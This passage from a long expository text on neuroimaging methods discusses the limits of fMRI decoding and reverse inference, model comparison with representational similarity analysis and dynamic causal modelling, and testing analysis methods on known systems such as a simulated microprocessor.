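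More recent decoding results don't settle this either. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) reports decoding two diagonal orientations from the primary visual cortex of two macaques with about 66% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The gratings were full-field, which keeps the edge away from most voxels, but the edge of the screen could still have contributed to the signal. The accuracy alone can't show whether the rest of the signal came from a coarse map or from columns.

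The explanation of the signal changed during this dispute, but the original accuracy stood. Some conclusions don't depend on the explanation. In another part of their experiment, Kamitani and Tong showed people two overlapping gratings and asked them to attend to one. A decoder trained on single gratings identified the attended one nearly 80% of the time. The image was the same whichever grating people attended to, so attention must have changed the activity in visual cortex, whether the decoder picked this up from columns, a coarse map or the edge.

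### When decoding fails

Decoding can also fail even when neurons carry plenty of information. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, compared fMRI with recordings of single neurons in the macaque face patches, regions involved in recognising faces. (MVPA, or multivariate pattern analysis, is a common name for this kind of decoding.) The monkeys saw the faces of five men. A decoder could identify which way a face was pointing from the fMRI patterns in every patch, but it could not identify whose face it was, even in the anterior patches, where the neurons carried this information very strongly.

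Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to how the neurons are arranged. Neurons that prefer the same viewpoint tend to cluster, while those that prefer the same person are more scattered. Suppose a voxel contains 100,000 neurons, and each fires one unit more for one of two faces. If 60% prefer the first face, the voxel's total differs by 20,000 units between the faces. If each neuron's preference is random, the typical difference is only √100,000, or about 316 units. The voxel's signal is then over 60 times weaker, although someone who recorded every neuron could easily identify the face in both cases.

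This failure isn't universal. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* (2015) reports telling two famous people apart from activity in a face region of the human brain. But the failure shows why a null result means little without a measurement model that predicts how large the signal should have been. *Differential weighting of information during aloud and silent reading* (2025), for example, reports that people's brain activity contained information about the look, spelling and sound of words, but reports finding none about their meaning. It would be odd to conclude that the readers' brains did not represent what the words meant.

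*Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026) uses Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to distinguish evidence that decoding is at chance from a lack of evidence. With enough data, this method could show that a voxel pattern contains no usable information about a face, but not that the neurons contain none.

*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023) describes a test of one theory of consciousness, which predicts that researchers can decode what a person is aware of from activity in the prefrontal cortex. If they can't, this would count against the theory only to the extent that neurons there with different responses are clustered enough for the measurement to distinguish them.

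Comparing decoding accuracy between regions is risky for the same reason. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, cite a study that decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from area MT+. Yet MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its neurons respond to direction, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. Someone who ranked the two areas by decoding accuracy would probably conclude, wrongly, that the primary visual cortex is the more specialised for motion.

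### Does the brain use what a decoder can read?

Ritchie and colleagues criticise what they call the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if a decoder can read information from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They use "represents" to mean that the pattern carries the information and plays a role in the brain because of it.

The main argument for the dictum is that a neuron can add up its inputs with different weights, much as a linear decoder does. If a weighted sum can extract some information, neurons further along could presumably extract it too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear decoder will use any difference between the conditions, including differences the brain ignores. The comparison also fails for fMRI because a neuron's inputs are spikes from particular cells, not voxels. A neuron may be able to use a scattered signal about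 a face that the scanner misses, and it has no access to the pattern of blood flow that the decoder uses.

Ritchie and colleagues quote studies and reviews that appear to rely on the dictum, which weakens the defence that no careful scientist does. A better defence is to require that the decoded information also predicts behaviour. In one experiment they describe, people judged the shapes of objects. A decoder could read the category of the shape from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly. In the lateral occipital cortex, which lies further along the visual pathway, it succeeded only on trials with correct answers. This suggests that people's answers depended on activity in the lateral occipital cortex, or at least on something that varied with it.

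Mistakes can be even more informative when a person can make several kinds of error. *Does decoding the brain tell us about the mind* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2021) describes a study in which codes in frontal and parietal regions, but not elsewhere, predicted which kind of error a person would make.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used reaction times to test whether decodable information is related to behaviour. A decoder that separates animate from inanimate objects draws a boundary between the patterns of brain activity they evoke. If the brain makes the decision in a similar way, objects whose patterns lie further from the boundary should be easier to classify, so people should respond to them faster.

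Grootswagers and colleagues trained decoders on small clusters of voxels throughout the scanned parts of the brain, using two existing datasets with 15 people each. They compared each picture's distance from the decoder's decision boundary with the reaction times of other people, who classified the same pictures online.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels where the decoder separated animate from inanimate | 11,745 | 8,824 |
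| Voxels where distance predicted reaction times to animate objects | 6,410 | 2,015 |
| Voxels where distance predicted reaction times to inanimate objects | 0 | 0 |

Decoding worked in much of the visual system, but among the regions that process what an object is, the link with reaction times was most common in the later stages. The gap between decoding and predicting behaviour was even larger for faces and bodies. Although 10,661 voxels distinguished faces from bodies, only 226 predicted how fast people recognised faces, and none predicted how fast they recognised bodies.

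These counts probably exaggerate the gap. A voxel that passes the test for decoding but narrowly fails the test for a correlation with behaviour counts as decodable but unrelated to behaviour. The second dataset also had only 27 animate objects, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The people in the scanner weren't classifying the objects, and Grootswagers and colleagues add that the brain might use the information in another task, or combine it over a larger area than their clusters covered.

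A correlation between reaction time and a pattern's distance from the decoder's boundary doesn't prove that the brain uses the decoded information. If colourful objects are easier to recognise and also evoke more distinctive patterns, distance will predict speed even in a region that plays no part in the decision. Ritchie and colleagues consider this method better than decoding alone, because it tests a specific account of how people turn a pattern into a decision, but they don't think it is enough to establish what a region represents. Grootswagers and colleagues agree that a decisive test has to change the activity. The same problem arises when researchers train probes on artificial networks. Hu and colleagues note that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how much the network's behaviour depends on the information.

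Successful decoding is some evidence that a region uses the decoded information. Suppose decoders succeed in 90% of the regions that use the information and in 60% of those that don't. Success is then 1.5 times as likely in a region that uses the information as in one that doesn't. The real percentages are unknown, but the percentage for regions that don't use the information may well be high, since decoders can exploit effects as indirect as the edge of a picture.

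### Reverse inference as decoding by hand

Reverse inference has the same structure as decoding. A researcher sees activity in a brain region, recalls that earlier studies of reward activated that region, and concludes that the participants felt rewarded. In effect, the researcher is acting as a decoder that uses only one region, was trained on a few remembered studies, and has never been tested on new data.

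*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes a study that found more activity in the striatum of rats when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* gives a similar example, in which people who disliked the American politician John Edwards were said to feel disgust at pictures of him because a brain region called the insula became more active.

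How much such an inference is worth depends on how often the region is active when the process is absent. Poldrack estimated this for language and Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe long associated with speech. The data came from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between experimental conditions from published studies. Poldrack counted how many of them reported activity in a cube 20 mm wide within Broca's area:

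| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166/869 = 19.1% of the language comparisons and 199/2,353 = 8.5% of the others. Suppose that before seeing the scan, a researcher thinks a task is as likely as not to involve language. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

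The Bayes factor, the ratio of the two percentages, is about 2.3. By a common convention, anything below 3 is weak evidence. The starting probability also matters a lot. If the researcher had given language a probability of 0.2, finding activity would raise it only to 0.36. Finding no activity is even weaker evidence, lowering a probability of 0.5 only to 0.47.

Smaller regions were more selective. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 with a cube 4 mm wide and fell to 1.7 with one 40 mm wide. Broca's area, as researchers usually define it, has about the volume of a cube 28 mm wide, so many inferences that mention it by name are probably near the weak end of this range.

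Poldrack did not recommend giving up reverse inference, and suggested that sets of regions might be more selective than single ones. If three regions each had a Bayes factor of 2.3 and their responses were independent given whether the process is present, their combined Bayes factor would be 2.3³, or about 12, which counts as strong evidence. Responses in real regions are correlated, so the true figure would usually be lower. A pattern classifier trained on many studies can learn these correlations, and researchers can then measure its accuracy on studies not used in training.

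Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) describe this kind of decoding as part of a wider effort to make such inferences systematic. It answers the complaint that reverse inference relies on whatever studies the researcher remembers. But the starting probability still has to suit the new task. About 27% of the comparisons in Poldrack's table involved language. With that as the starting probability, activity in Broca's area would make language 45% likely, not 69%.

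The classifier also depends on the labels in the database. Poldrack found that these were much coarser than the processes psychologists study. This is why Poldrack and Yarkoni discuss ontologies, which are formal descriptions of mental processes and how they relate. Finer labels would not help if the processes always occurred together. If every study of grammar in the database also required people to hold long sentences in memory, a classifier could recognise these studies perfectly without showing whether the activity reflected grammar or memory.

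## Comparing candidate mechanisms against coarse brain data

Since quite different mechanisms can give a decoder the same accuracy, researchers need another way to choose between them. They can turn each candidate into a model that generates its own data, then check which of the simulated data resemble the recording. This takes five steps:

1. Write each candidate as a working model that receives the same stimuli as the participants and calculates the activity of its parts.
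2. Pass that activity through a measurement model, which turns it into simulated voxels or electrode readings.
3. Compute several summary statistics of the simulated data.
4. Compute the same statistics from the real data and compare them, trying every plausible value of whatever is unknown, such as how widely a voxel averages.
5. Report every candidate that survives, even if one fits better than the rest.

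The third step avoids having to match a model's units to particular voxels. A model can predict how responses should vary across a whole region, but not how a particular voxel will respond, because nobody knows exactly which neurons that voxel contains. An encoding model, by contrast, needs a weight for every unit in every voxel, which takes a lot of data when there are hundreds of thousands of units.

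### Dissimilarity matrices and averaging

One widely used summary is the dissimilarity matrix, a table showing how much the activity patterns evoked by each pair of stimuli differ. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes one matrix from a model and another from brain data, then measures how well they agree, often with a correlation. Because the matrix contains only comparisons between stimuli, the researcher doesn't have to decide which model unit corresponds to which voxel.

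Recording only part of a region doesn't necessarily distort the matrix much. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that the distances between patterns stay roughly the same if we replace the neurons with a much smaller number of randomly weighted sums of their activity. The number of sums needed grows with the logarithm of the number of stimuli and doesn't depend on the number of neurons. This may explain why recordings from single cells and fMRI scans have sometimes produced surprisingly similar matrices.

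But a voxel averages neighbouring neurons, not a random selection of them. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen give an example from primary visual cortex in which this averaging reverses the pattern of similarities. The stimuli are eight discs, each with a horizontal or vertical bar in the left half, the right half or both.

In a simple version of the example, each of four groups of neurons responds to one orientation in one half of the disc, with activity 1 if its bar is present and 0 if it isn't. Each of two voxels averages the two groups for one half. Two horizontal bars give the neural pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) and two vertical bars give (0, 1, 0, 1). The squared distance between these patterns is 4, but both discs give the voxel pattern (0.5, 0.5), so the distance between voxel patterns is 0. The table covers every kind of pair.

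| Pair of discs | Number of pairs | Squared distance, neurons | Squared distance, voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bars each, both orientations different | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Two bars each, one orientation different | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| One bar each, same half, different orientations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One bar each, different halves | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| One bar and two bars, same orientation in the shared half | 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
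| One bar and two bars, different orientation in the shared half | 8 | 3 | 0.25 |

The discs whose neuronal responses differ most have identical voxel responses. Across all 28 pairs, the neuronal and voxel distances have a correlation of −0.21. An exactly correct model of these neurons would therefore not match the scan, while a model that ignored orientation would fit perfectly. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen present this as a worst case, and real voxels probably keep some information about orientation.

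### Recovering the right layer of a network

To test how much averaging matters with ordinary pictures, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen used an artificial network in place of a brain. The network, AlexNet, dates from 2012 and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each of its first five layers contains many maps of the image, one per feature the layer detects, so the units have a spatial layout that a simulated voxel can average over. Each layer served in turn as the true mechanism, with all five as candidates each time.

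The stimuli were 92 photographs of objects, which form 92 × 91 / 2 = 4,186 pairs. For each layer, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen simulated 12 participants with 500 voxels each. The simulated participants differed in how widely their voxels averaged and how noisy their data were, and neither value was available to the analysis.

Noise makes patterns look more different than they are. If two stimuli evoke the same response in a voxel, but each measurement has independent noise with a variance of 1, the squared difference between the measurements still averages 2. To avoid this bias, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen measured each difference in separate parts of the data and multiplied the results. When the true difference is 0, independent errors produce positive and negative products that cancel out on average.

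They then compared three analyses of the same simulated data:

| Analysis | Layers identified correctly from 12 participants |
|---|---|
| Standard RSA, no measurement model | 1, 2 and 5 |
| Probabilistic RSA, no measurement model | 1 and 3 |
| Probabilistic RSA with a measurement model | All five |

Standard RSA identified the wrong layer when the true one was layer 3 or 4. Even when it identified the correct layer, that layer never scored significantly higher than all the other layers.

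Probabilistic RSA gives each candidate a probability, using Bayes' rule:

p(m | d) = p(m) × Σᵢ p(d | m, θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / Σⱼ [p(mⱼ) × Σᵢ p(d | mⱼ, θᵢ) p(θᵢ)]

Here d is the measured dissimilarity matrix, m is a candidate layer and θ is the width over which a voxel averages. The numerator is the layer's probability before the scan times the probability of the measured matrix if that layer had produced it, averaged over the possible widths. The denominator is the sum of this quantity over all the candidates, which makes their probabilities add up to 1. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen gave each layer a starting probability of 1/5 and considered 20 equally likely widths.

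Suppose there are only two layers and two widths, with each layer equally likely beforehand and each width equally likely too. The data have a probability of 0.08 under layer A if voxels average narrowly and 0 if they average widely. Under layer B, the probability is 0.03 for either width. Averaging over the widths gives 0.04 for A and 0.03 for B, so A has a probability of 0.04/0.07, or 57%. If the researcher had wrongly assumed wide averaging, A would have had a probability of 0.

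Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen combined the results by multiplying each participant's probabilities together and rescaling. If the odds for one of two candidates are 4 to 3 in each of 12 participants, the combined odds are (4/3)¹² ≈ 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. A small bias shared by all participants grows just as quickly. This may be why probabilistic RSA without a measurement model assigned layer 3 a probability close to 1 when the true layer was 2, 4 or 5.

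With the measurement model, the analysis identified the right layer for 58 of the 60 simulated participants, and in all five groups the right layer had a probability close to 1. The layers were distinguishable in principle because each layer's matrix followed its own path as the averaging width changed, and the paths of different layers didn't cross. This was true even though two matrices from the same layer with different averaging widths were often less alike than matrices from two different layers.

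However, the true layer was always one of the candidates, and the measurement model had the same form as the process that generated the data. A researcher studying a real brain can't assume either condition holds. If the true mechanism were missing, the candidates' probabilities would still sum to 1, and a wrong candidate might get a probability close to 1.

Standard RSA's noise ceiling did correctly indicate that something was missing from the analysis. The ceiling is an estimate of the score that the true model should reach, given the noise and the differences between participants. When the true layer was 2, 3, 4 or 5, its score fell below the ceiling. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen list a similar check for probabilistic RSA as future work, along with testing the method on real fMRI data.

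### Why responses fall when a stimulus repeats

Alink and colleagues had real scans and no known answer when they compared their twelve models of repetition suppression. In each model, a neuron has a tuning curve, which is highest for its preferred stimulus. The models combine four kinds of change with three ranges. When a stimulus repeats, the curve can:

- become lower (scaling)
- become narrower (sharpening)
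- move away from the repeated stimulus (repulsion)
- move towards the repeated stimulus (attraction).

The change can affect all neurons equally (global), mainly those whose preferred stimulus is close to the repeated one (local), or mainly the others (remote). Local scaling, for example, multiplies a neuron's response by:

c = a + (1 − a) × d/b, up to a maximum of 1

Here d is the distance between the neuron's preferred stimulus and the repeated one. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, which fitted the face data, a neuron that prefers exactly the repeated stimulus loses 30% of its response. One at a distance of 0.1 loses 15%, and one at 0.2 or more loses nothing.

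The measurement model was simple: each of 200 voxels averaged eight groups of neurons with randomly chosen preferences, plus some noise. In one of the real experiments, 18 people saw faces and scrambled faces, and Alink and colleagues analysed a region of the fusiform cortex that responds to faces. In the other, 18 people saw gratings with two orientations, and the data came from the primary visual cortex. Repetition changed the six features as follows:

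| Feature | Faces | Gratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average response | Fell | Fell |
| Correlation between patterns for the same kind of stimulus | Fell | Fell |
| Correlation between patterns for different kinds of stimulus | Fell | Fell |
| Difference between these two correlations | Fell | Rose |
| Loss of response in more selective voxels | Larger | Smaller |
| Loss of response in voxels with larger responses | Larger | Larger |

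The fourth feature is how easily a decoder can separate the two kinds of stimulus. Repetition lowered decoding accuracy from 70% to 61% for faces and scrambled faces, but raised it from 56% to 69% for the gratings.

Alink and colleagues first let each model use different parameter values for each feature. Six models could then match the face data (local and remote scaling, all three kinds of sharpening, and global repulsion), and three could match the grating data (local scaling, local sharpening and remote attraction). This test was lenient, because all six features came from the same neurons, whose tuning curves can't be narrow for one statistic and wide for another. When each model had to use one set of values for all six features, only local scaling could still match the data.

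Local scaling could explain why decoding got worse for faces but better for gratings. Its effect on decoding depends on the width of the tuning curves, which were narrow in the fit to the face data and wider in the fit to the grating data. Without the extra parameter b, local scaling reduces to the fatigue account, which matched the face data but not the grating data.

The comparison used only the direction of each effect, which makes it easier for a flexible model to succeed. If the six directions were independent coin flips, one parameter combination in 64 would match all of them by chance, or about ten of the 648 that Alink and colleagues tried for local scaling. The directions aren't independent, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that a few successful combinations are modest evidence for a model.

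### Noise and the number of neurons in a voxel

Ramírez and Merriam (2020), in *Forward models of repetition suppression depend critically on assumptions of noise*, reported an error in Alink and colleagues' simulation code. Alink and colleagues had meant to add noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, but the code drew values uniformly between 0 and 0.1, which gives a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.029. The variance of the noise was therefore too small by a factor of (0.1/0.029)² ≈ 12.

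When Ramírez and Merriam corrected the noise, none of the 648 versions of local scaling matched all six features of the grating data. At a higher signal-to-noise ratio, local scaling fitted again, but so did local sharpening. The researchers estimated that this ratio was markedly lower in the real scans than in the simulations that fitted.

Ramírez and Merriam also criticised the choice of eight groups of neurons per voxel. If the groups have random preferences, the difference between a voxel's responses to two stimuli typically shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, so going from 8 to 16 would reduce it by about 29%. When they doubled the number of groups in the version of local scaling that had fitted the gratings best, decoding got worse with repetition instead of better. Alink and colleagues had stated that the number of groups made no qualitative difference.

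In *Reply to ‘Forward models of repetition suppression depend critically on assumptions’*, Alink, Abdulrahman and Henson (2020) accepted the error and ran a wider search, varying the noise and the number of groups (from 4 to 32). Local scaling and local sharpening could both match the grating data, but local sharpening needed a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 90 to 105, compared with about 32 for local scaling, and worked with fewer combinations of parameter values. Only local scaling fitted the face data, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.

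Ramírez and Merriam's comment didn't address the face experiment, so the face data still favour local scaling over the other eleven models. The grating data leave at least two candidates, and both may require less noise than the scans contained. Alink and colleagues replied that it is hard to measure how noisy response patterns are, because noise is correlated between trials and between voxels, and different features are sensitive to different kinds of noise. If so, the grating experiment can't firmly support either model until someone establishes how noisy the data were.

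Alink and colleagues prefer local scaling because it is the only model that fits both experiments. This argument from simplicity assumes that face regions and the primary visual cortex adapt in the same way. If they don't, the grating results could reflect sharpening and the face results could reflect scaling.

*Repetition suppression and its contextual determinants in predictive coding* describes two mechanisms that the comparison left out. One is facilitation, which would lower the BOLD signal because the faster responses are also shorter. In the other, neurons fire less overall but more in synchrony. None of the twelve models includes timing, so the success of local scaling doesn't count against either mechanism.

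### From the direction of an effect to its size

Richter, Heilbron and de Lange (2022), in *Dampened sensory representations for expected input across the ventral visual stream*, applied similar models to a related effect, the brain's weaker response to pictures that people expect than to pictures that surprise them. On one account, expectation mainly suppresses neurons that prefer the expected picture, which removes redundant information. On another, often called "sharpening", it mainly suppresses neurons that prefer something else, which leaves a smaller but clearer signal. Despite the name, individual tuning curves don't have to become narrower.

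Richter and colleagues combined scans of 56 people from two earlier studies and measured seven features, six of them similar to those in the repetition study. They compared six models, which differ in whether the height or the width of the tuning curves changes and whether the change is local, remote or global. They estimated the noise from separate data and used simulated data to check that their analysis could recover a known mechanism.

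Matching the directions of the effects ruled out few models. In the primary visual cortex, four of the six models matched all seven directions with at least one set of parameter values. In two higher visual areas, all six did. The matching models included both of the opposing accounts, so the directions alone couldn't settle the study's question. Richter and colleagues suggest that their finer search, wider range of stimuli and more realistic noise may have given the models more flexibility than in the repetition study.

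In the primary visual cortex, the model of a global reduction in response matched every direction for 93% of its parameter combinations, compared with 85% for the local reduction model and 7% for the next best model. Counting matches this way would slightly favour the global model over the local one.

The result was different when Richter and colleagues compared the sizes of the effects. They calculated the average squared difference between the simulated and measured effects, giving less weight to features that varied a lot between simulated participants. In the primary visual cortex, the local reduction model fitted significantly better than all five alternatives. In the two higher areas, it fitted better than the model that suppresses neurons with other preferences, but its best version was not clearly better than a model that narrows the tuning curves of neurons that prefer the expected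 picture.

In all three areas, the data therefore favour suppression of neurons tuned to the expected picture over suppression of the others. They are less informative about what happens to those neurons in the higher areas. Even the best model visibly overestimated how much the average response fell and underestimated how much the fall varied between voxels. All six models are approximations, and a better model of how voxels sample neurons could change the ranking.

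### Dynamic causal modelling

The models so far describe neurons within one region. Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) compares accounts of how regions influence one another. Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues (2019), in *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1*, describe a model with a neural layer and a measurement layer on top of it. The standard neural layer for fMRI is:

dz/dt = (A + u₁B₁ + u₂B₂ + …)z + Cu

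The vector z holds one activity level for each region, and u holds the experimental conditions, such as whether a picture is on the screen. A gives the usual strength of each connection, each B gives the amount by which one condition changes those strengths, and C gives the direct effect of the conditions on each region. The measurement layer converts z into blood flow, blood volume and deoxyhaemoglobin, and then into a noisy BOLD signal. DCM fits both layers together, which allows for differences in the blood response between regions.

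Suppose a stimulus (u₁) activates region 1, which then activates region 2, and paying attention (u₂) increases the response of region 2. Attention could strengthen the connection or drive region 2 directly:

- both models, region 1: dz₁/dt = −0.5z₁ + u₁
- stronger connection, region 2: dz₂/dt = −0.5z₂ + (0.2 + 0.2u₂)z₁
- direct drive, region 2: dz₂/dt = −0.5z₂ + 0.2z₁ + 0.4u₂

The term −0.5z makes activity die away when there is no input. With the stimulus on, region 1 settles at 1/0.5 = 2. Setting dz₂/dt to 0 gives the level at which region 2 settles:

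| Condition | Stronger connection | Direct drive |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stimulus and attention | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Attention only | 0 | 0.8 |

An experiment that always showed a stimulus could hardly distinguish these mechanisms, because they differ only briefly while the activity settles, and the slow blood response would blur the difference. Adding a condition with attention but no stimulus separates them clearly. Zeidman and colleagues so recommend varying at least two factors independently, often one that drives responses and one that changes the task or context.

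DCM ranks models by their evidence, which is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the parameter values the researcher considered plausible beforehand. Probabilistic RSA averages in the same way over voxel widths. The logarithm of the evidence equals accuracy minus complexity, where complexity measures how far the parameters had to move from their expected values to fit the data. If an extra connection raises accuracy by 5 and complexity by 2, the log evidence rises by 3, which favours the larger model by e³, or about 20 to 1.

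The exact average is usually too hard to calculate, so DCM uses an approximation called the free energy. *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* (Penny, 2012) found in simulations that the free energy selected models better than AIC or BIC.

Researchers can compare measurement models in the same way. In *Comparing hemodynamic models with DCM*, Stephan, Weiskopf and colleagues (2007) kept one neural model of the visual areas and tried eight versions of the equation that converts blood volume and deoxyhaemoglobin into the BOLD signal. One uncertain quantity was the ratio of signal from inside the blood vessels to signal from outside them, which earlier work had set at 0.4 or 1.43. Using data from 12 people, they found the most evidence for a nonlinear equation with this ratio estimated separately for each region. But the evidence is always for the neural and measurement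 models together, so an error in the neural model could make the wrong BOLD equation look better.

### The dispute over dynamic causal modelling

In 2012, Gabriele Lohmann and three colleagues criticised DCM on three grounds: the number of possible models grows explosively, the model selection procedure may not be valid, and researchers don't adequately check whether the selected model is right. Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan replied in *Model selection and gobbledygook* (2013), and the critics responded in *Response to commentaries on our paper* (Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues, 2013).

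Four regions have 12 possible one-way connections between them. If each can be absent, present, or present and changed by the task, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. With six regions there are 30 connections and about 200 trillion models. *Task load modulates network interactions between bilateral fronto-parietal and cerebellar areas* notes that most dynamic causal modelling studies include only about four to six regions, because larger models take longer to compute, have more parameters for the same data and are harder to interpret. But if a missing region drives two others, the model may include a connection between them that doesn't exist.

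Advocates of DCM have developed ways to search more models. *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* describes comparing hundreds of models as commonplace. In *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012) examined a shortcut that fits only the largest model and uses that fit to approximate the evidence for every smaller one. More recently, *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* reported estimating all 65,536 models in one set ten times, but noted that researchers know little about the best way to search. These methods make the number of models less of a problem, at least for small networks.

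With many candidates, the best model may be only slightly better than the others. Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, therefore recommend comparing families of models that share a feature. Suppose eight models are equally likely beforehand, and four of them include a connection from region 1 to region 2. After the scan, their probabilities might be:

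- with the connection: 19%, 19%, 19% and 19%
- without the connection: 24%, 0%, 0% and 0%

The best single model lacks the connection, but the probability that the connection exists is 76%. Reporting this probability reflects the data better than naming the best model, and it keeps all the surviving models in the result. It still depends on at least one of the eight models being a reasonable description of the brain.

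That assumption makes the criticism about checking the selected model especially important. Evidence compares models with one another, so it can favor one by 1,000 to 1 even if that model explains very little of the signal. The software that Zeidman and colleagues describe helps catch this problem by reporting how much variance a model explains. But a model that explains most of the variance could still have the wrong connections if another network would produce similar signals.

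Imaging researchers disagreed about how much damage the criticism did. In an exchange on Poldrack's blog (2013), one participant thought the theory behind DCM was mostly reasonable but was sceptical of its use with fMRI, especially by people who "just punch the button". The same person thought Lohmann and colleagues had described many of the problems well, and was unimpressed by the reply. Some of DCM's developers had also warned, in *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling* (Stephan, Penny and colleagues, 2010), that users need a good knowledge of the theory to avoid pitfalls.

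If the same model wins when an experiment is repeated, noise alone is less likely to explain the result. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* compared 48 models of voluntary action and found that the same model won when a group of healthy people was scanned again on another day. In this group, choosing between models was more reliable than estimating connection strengths. A different model won for patients with Parkinson's disease who had stopped taking their medication. An error in the measurement model or a brain region missing from the models could still make the same wrong model win in both of the healthy group's scans.

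A stronger check is whether a fitted model's estimates predict a fact about the participants that wasn't used to fit it. Brodersen, Schofield and colleagues (2011), in *Generative Embedding for Model-Based Classification of fMRI Data*, fitted a DCM to scans of people listening to speech, then trained a classifier on the estimated connection strengths. It distinguished people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, from healthy people with 98% accuracy, significantly better than classifiers that used regional activity or correlations between regions. The estimates therefore contained information about the disorder. But this is also a decoding result, and a classifier could succeed even if the estimates were systematically wrong, as long as they differed between patients and healthy people.

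## Checking the method on systems whose mechanism is known

Brodersen and colleagues could check their classifier against each person's diagnosis, but they couldn't check the connection strengths it relied on, because nobody knows the true strengths in a living human brain. Researchers can make this kind of check on a simulated or engineered system whose mechanism is known, such as a computer chip, a simulated animal or an artificial network built to run a known algorithm. They record from the system as if it were a brain, apply the method and compare the result with the known mechanism.

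If a method fails on a known system when every part is recorded without noise, there is little reason to trust it on a brain, where conditions are worse. Passing the same test is weaker evidence, because the test can be easier than the real experiment. In Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's simulation with AlexNet, for example, the analysis identified the right layer, but the right layer was always among the candidates.

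Researchers also need to test the method on at least two known systems with different mechanisms, to find out whether its result changes when the mechanism does. A method that reports feedback connections in every network it analyses, for example, will pass a test on any network that has them.

### A microprocessor in place of a brain

In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's retelling (*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, 2014), an engineer would trace the circuit, while a biologist would get a hundred radios, remove one transistor from each and note what happened to the sound.

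Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried a version of this idea on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run old video games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording used *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing.

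Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. One of these parts might be an adder, which adds two numbers held in registers (small stores) and writes the result back. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked how much of this explanation the standard analyses of neuroscience would recover.

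| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as ones that store a state and ones that invert a signal | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | Some are necessary for only one game | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few are strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
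| Correlate pairs among 64 transistors | Very weak correlations, although the group as a whole is coordinated | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Average activity within regions | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences, some false or missing ones | Which regions influence which |
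| Reduce all the activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the memory signal | These signals exist, but reveal little about how the chip processes instructions |

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Of the transistors, 1,565 had no effect when disabled, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Some of the 186 could easily be mistaken for "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

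A shared part can look specialised if only one game needs it during the test. Suppose a transistor handles the carry into the highest digit of a sum, and only *Donkey Kong* adds numbers large enough to produce that carry before its first frame. Disabling the transistor would stop only *Donkey Kong*, although the transistor is used for general arithmetic and another game might need it a minute later.

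The regional averages are the closest equivalent to a brain scan or a local field potential. Jonas and Kording added up the switching in each region, giving less weight to transistors further from its centre, and smoothed the total over time. The results looked surprisingly like brain signals, with distinct rhythms in each region and power that fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Some neuroscientists take that power law as a strong sign that a brain is in a "critical" state. A chip with one type of element and no critical state can also produce it, so finding it in a brain is weak evidence for that state.

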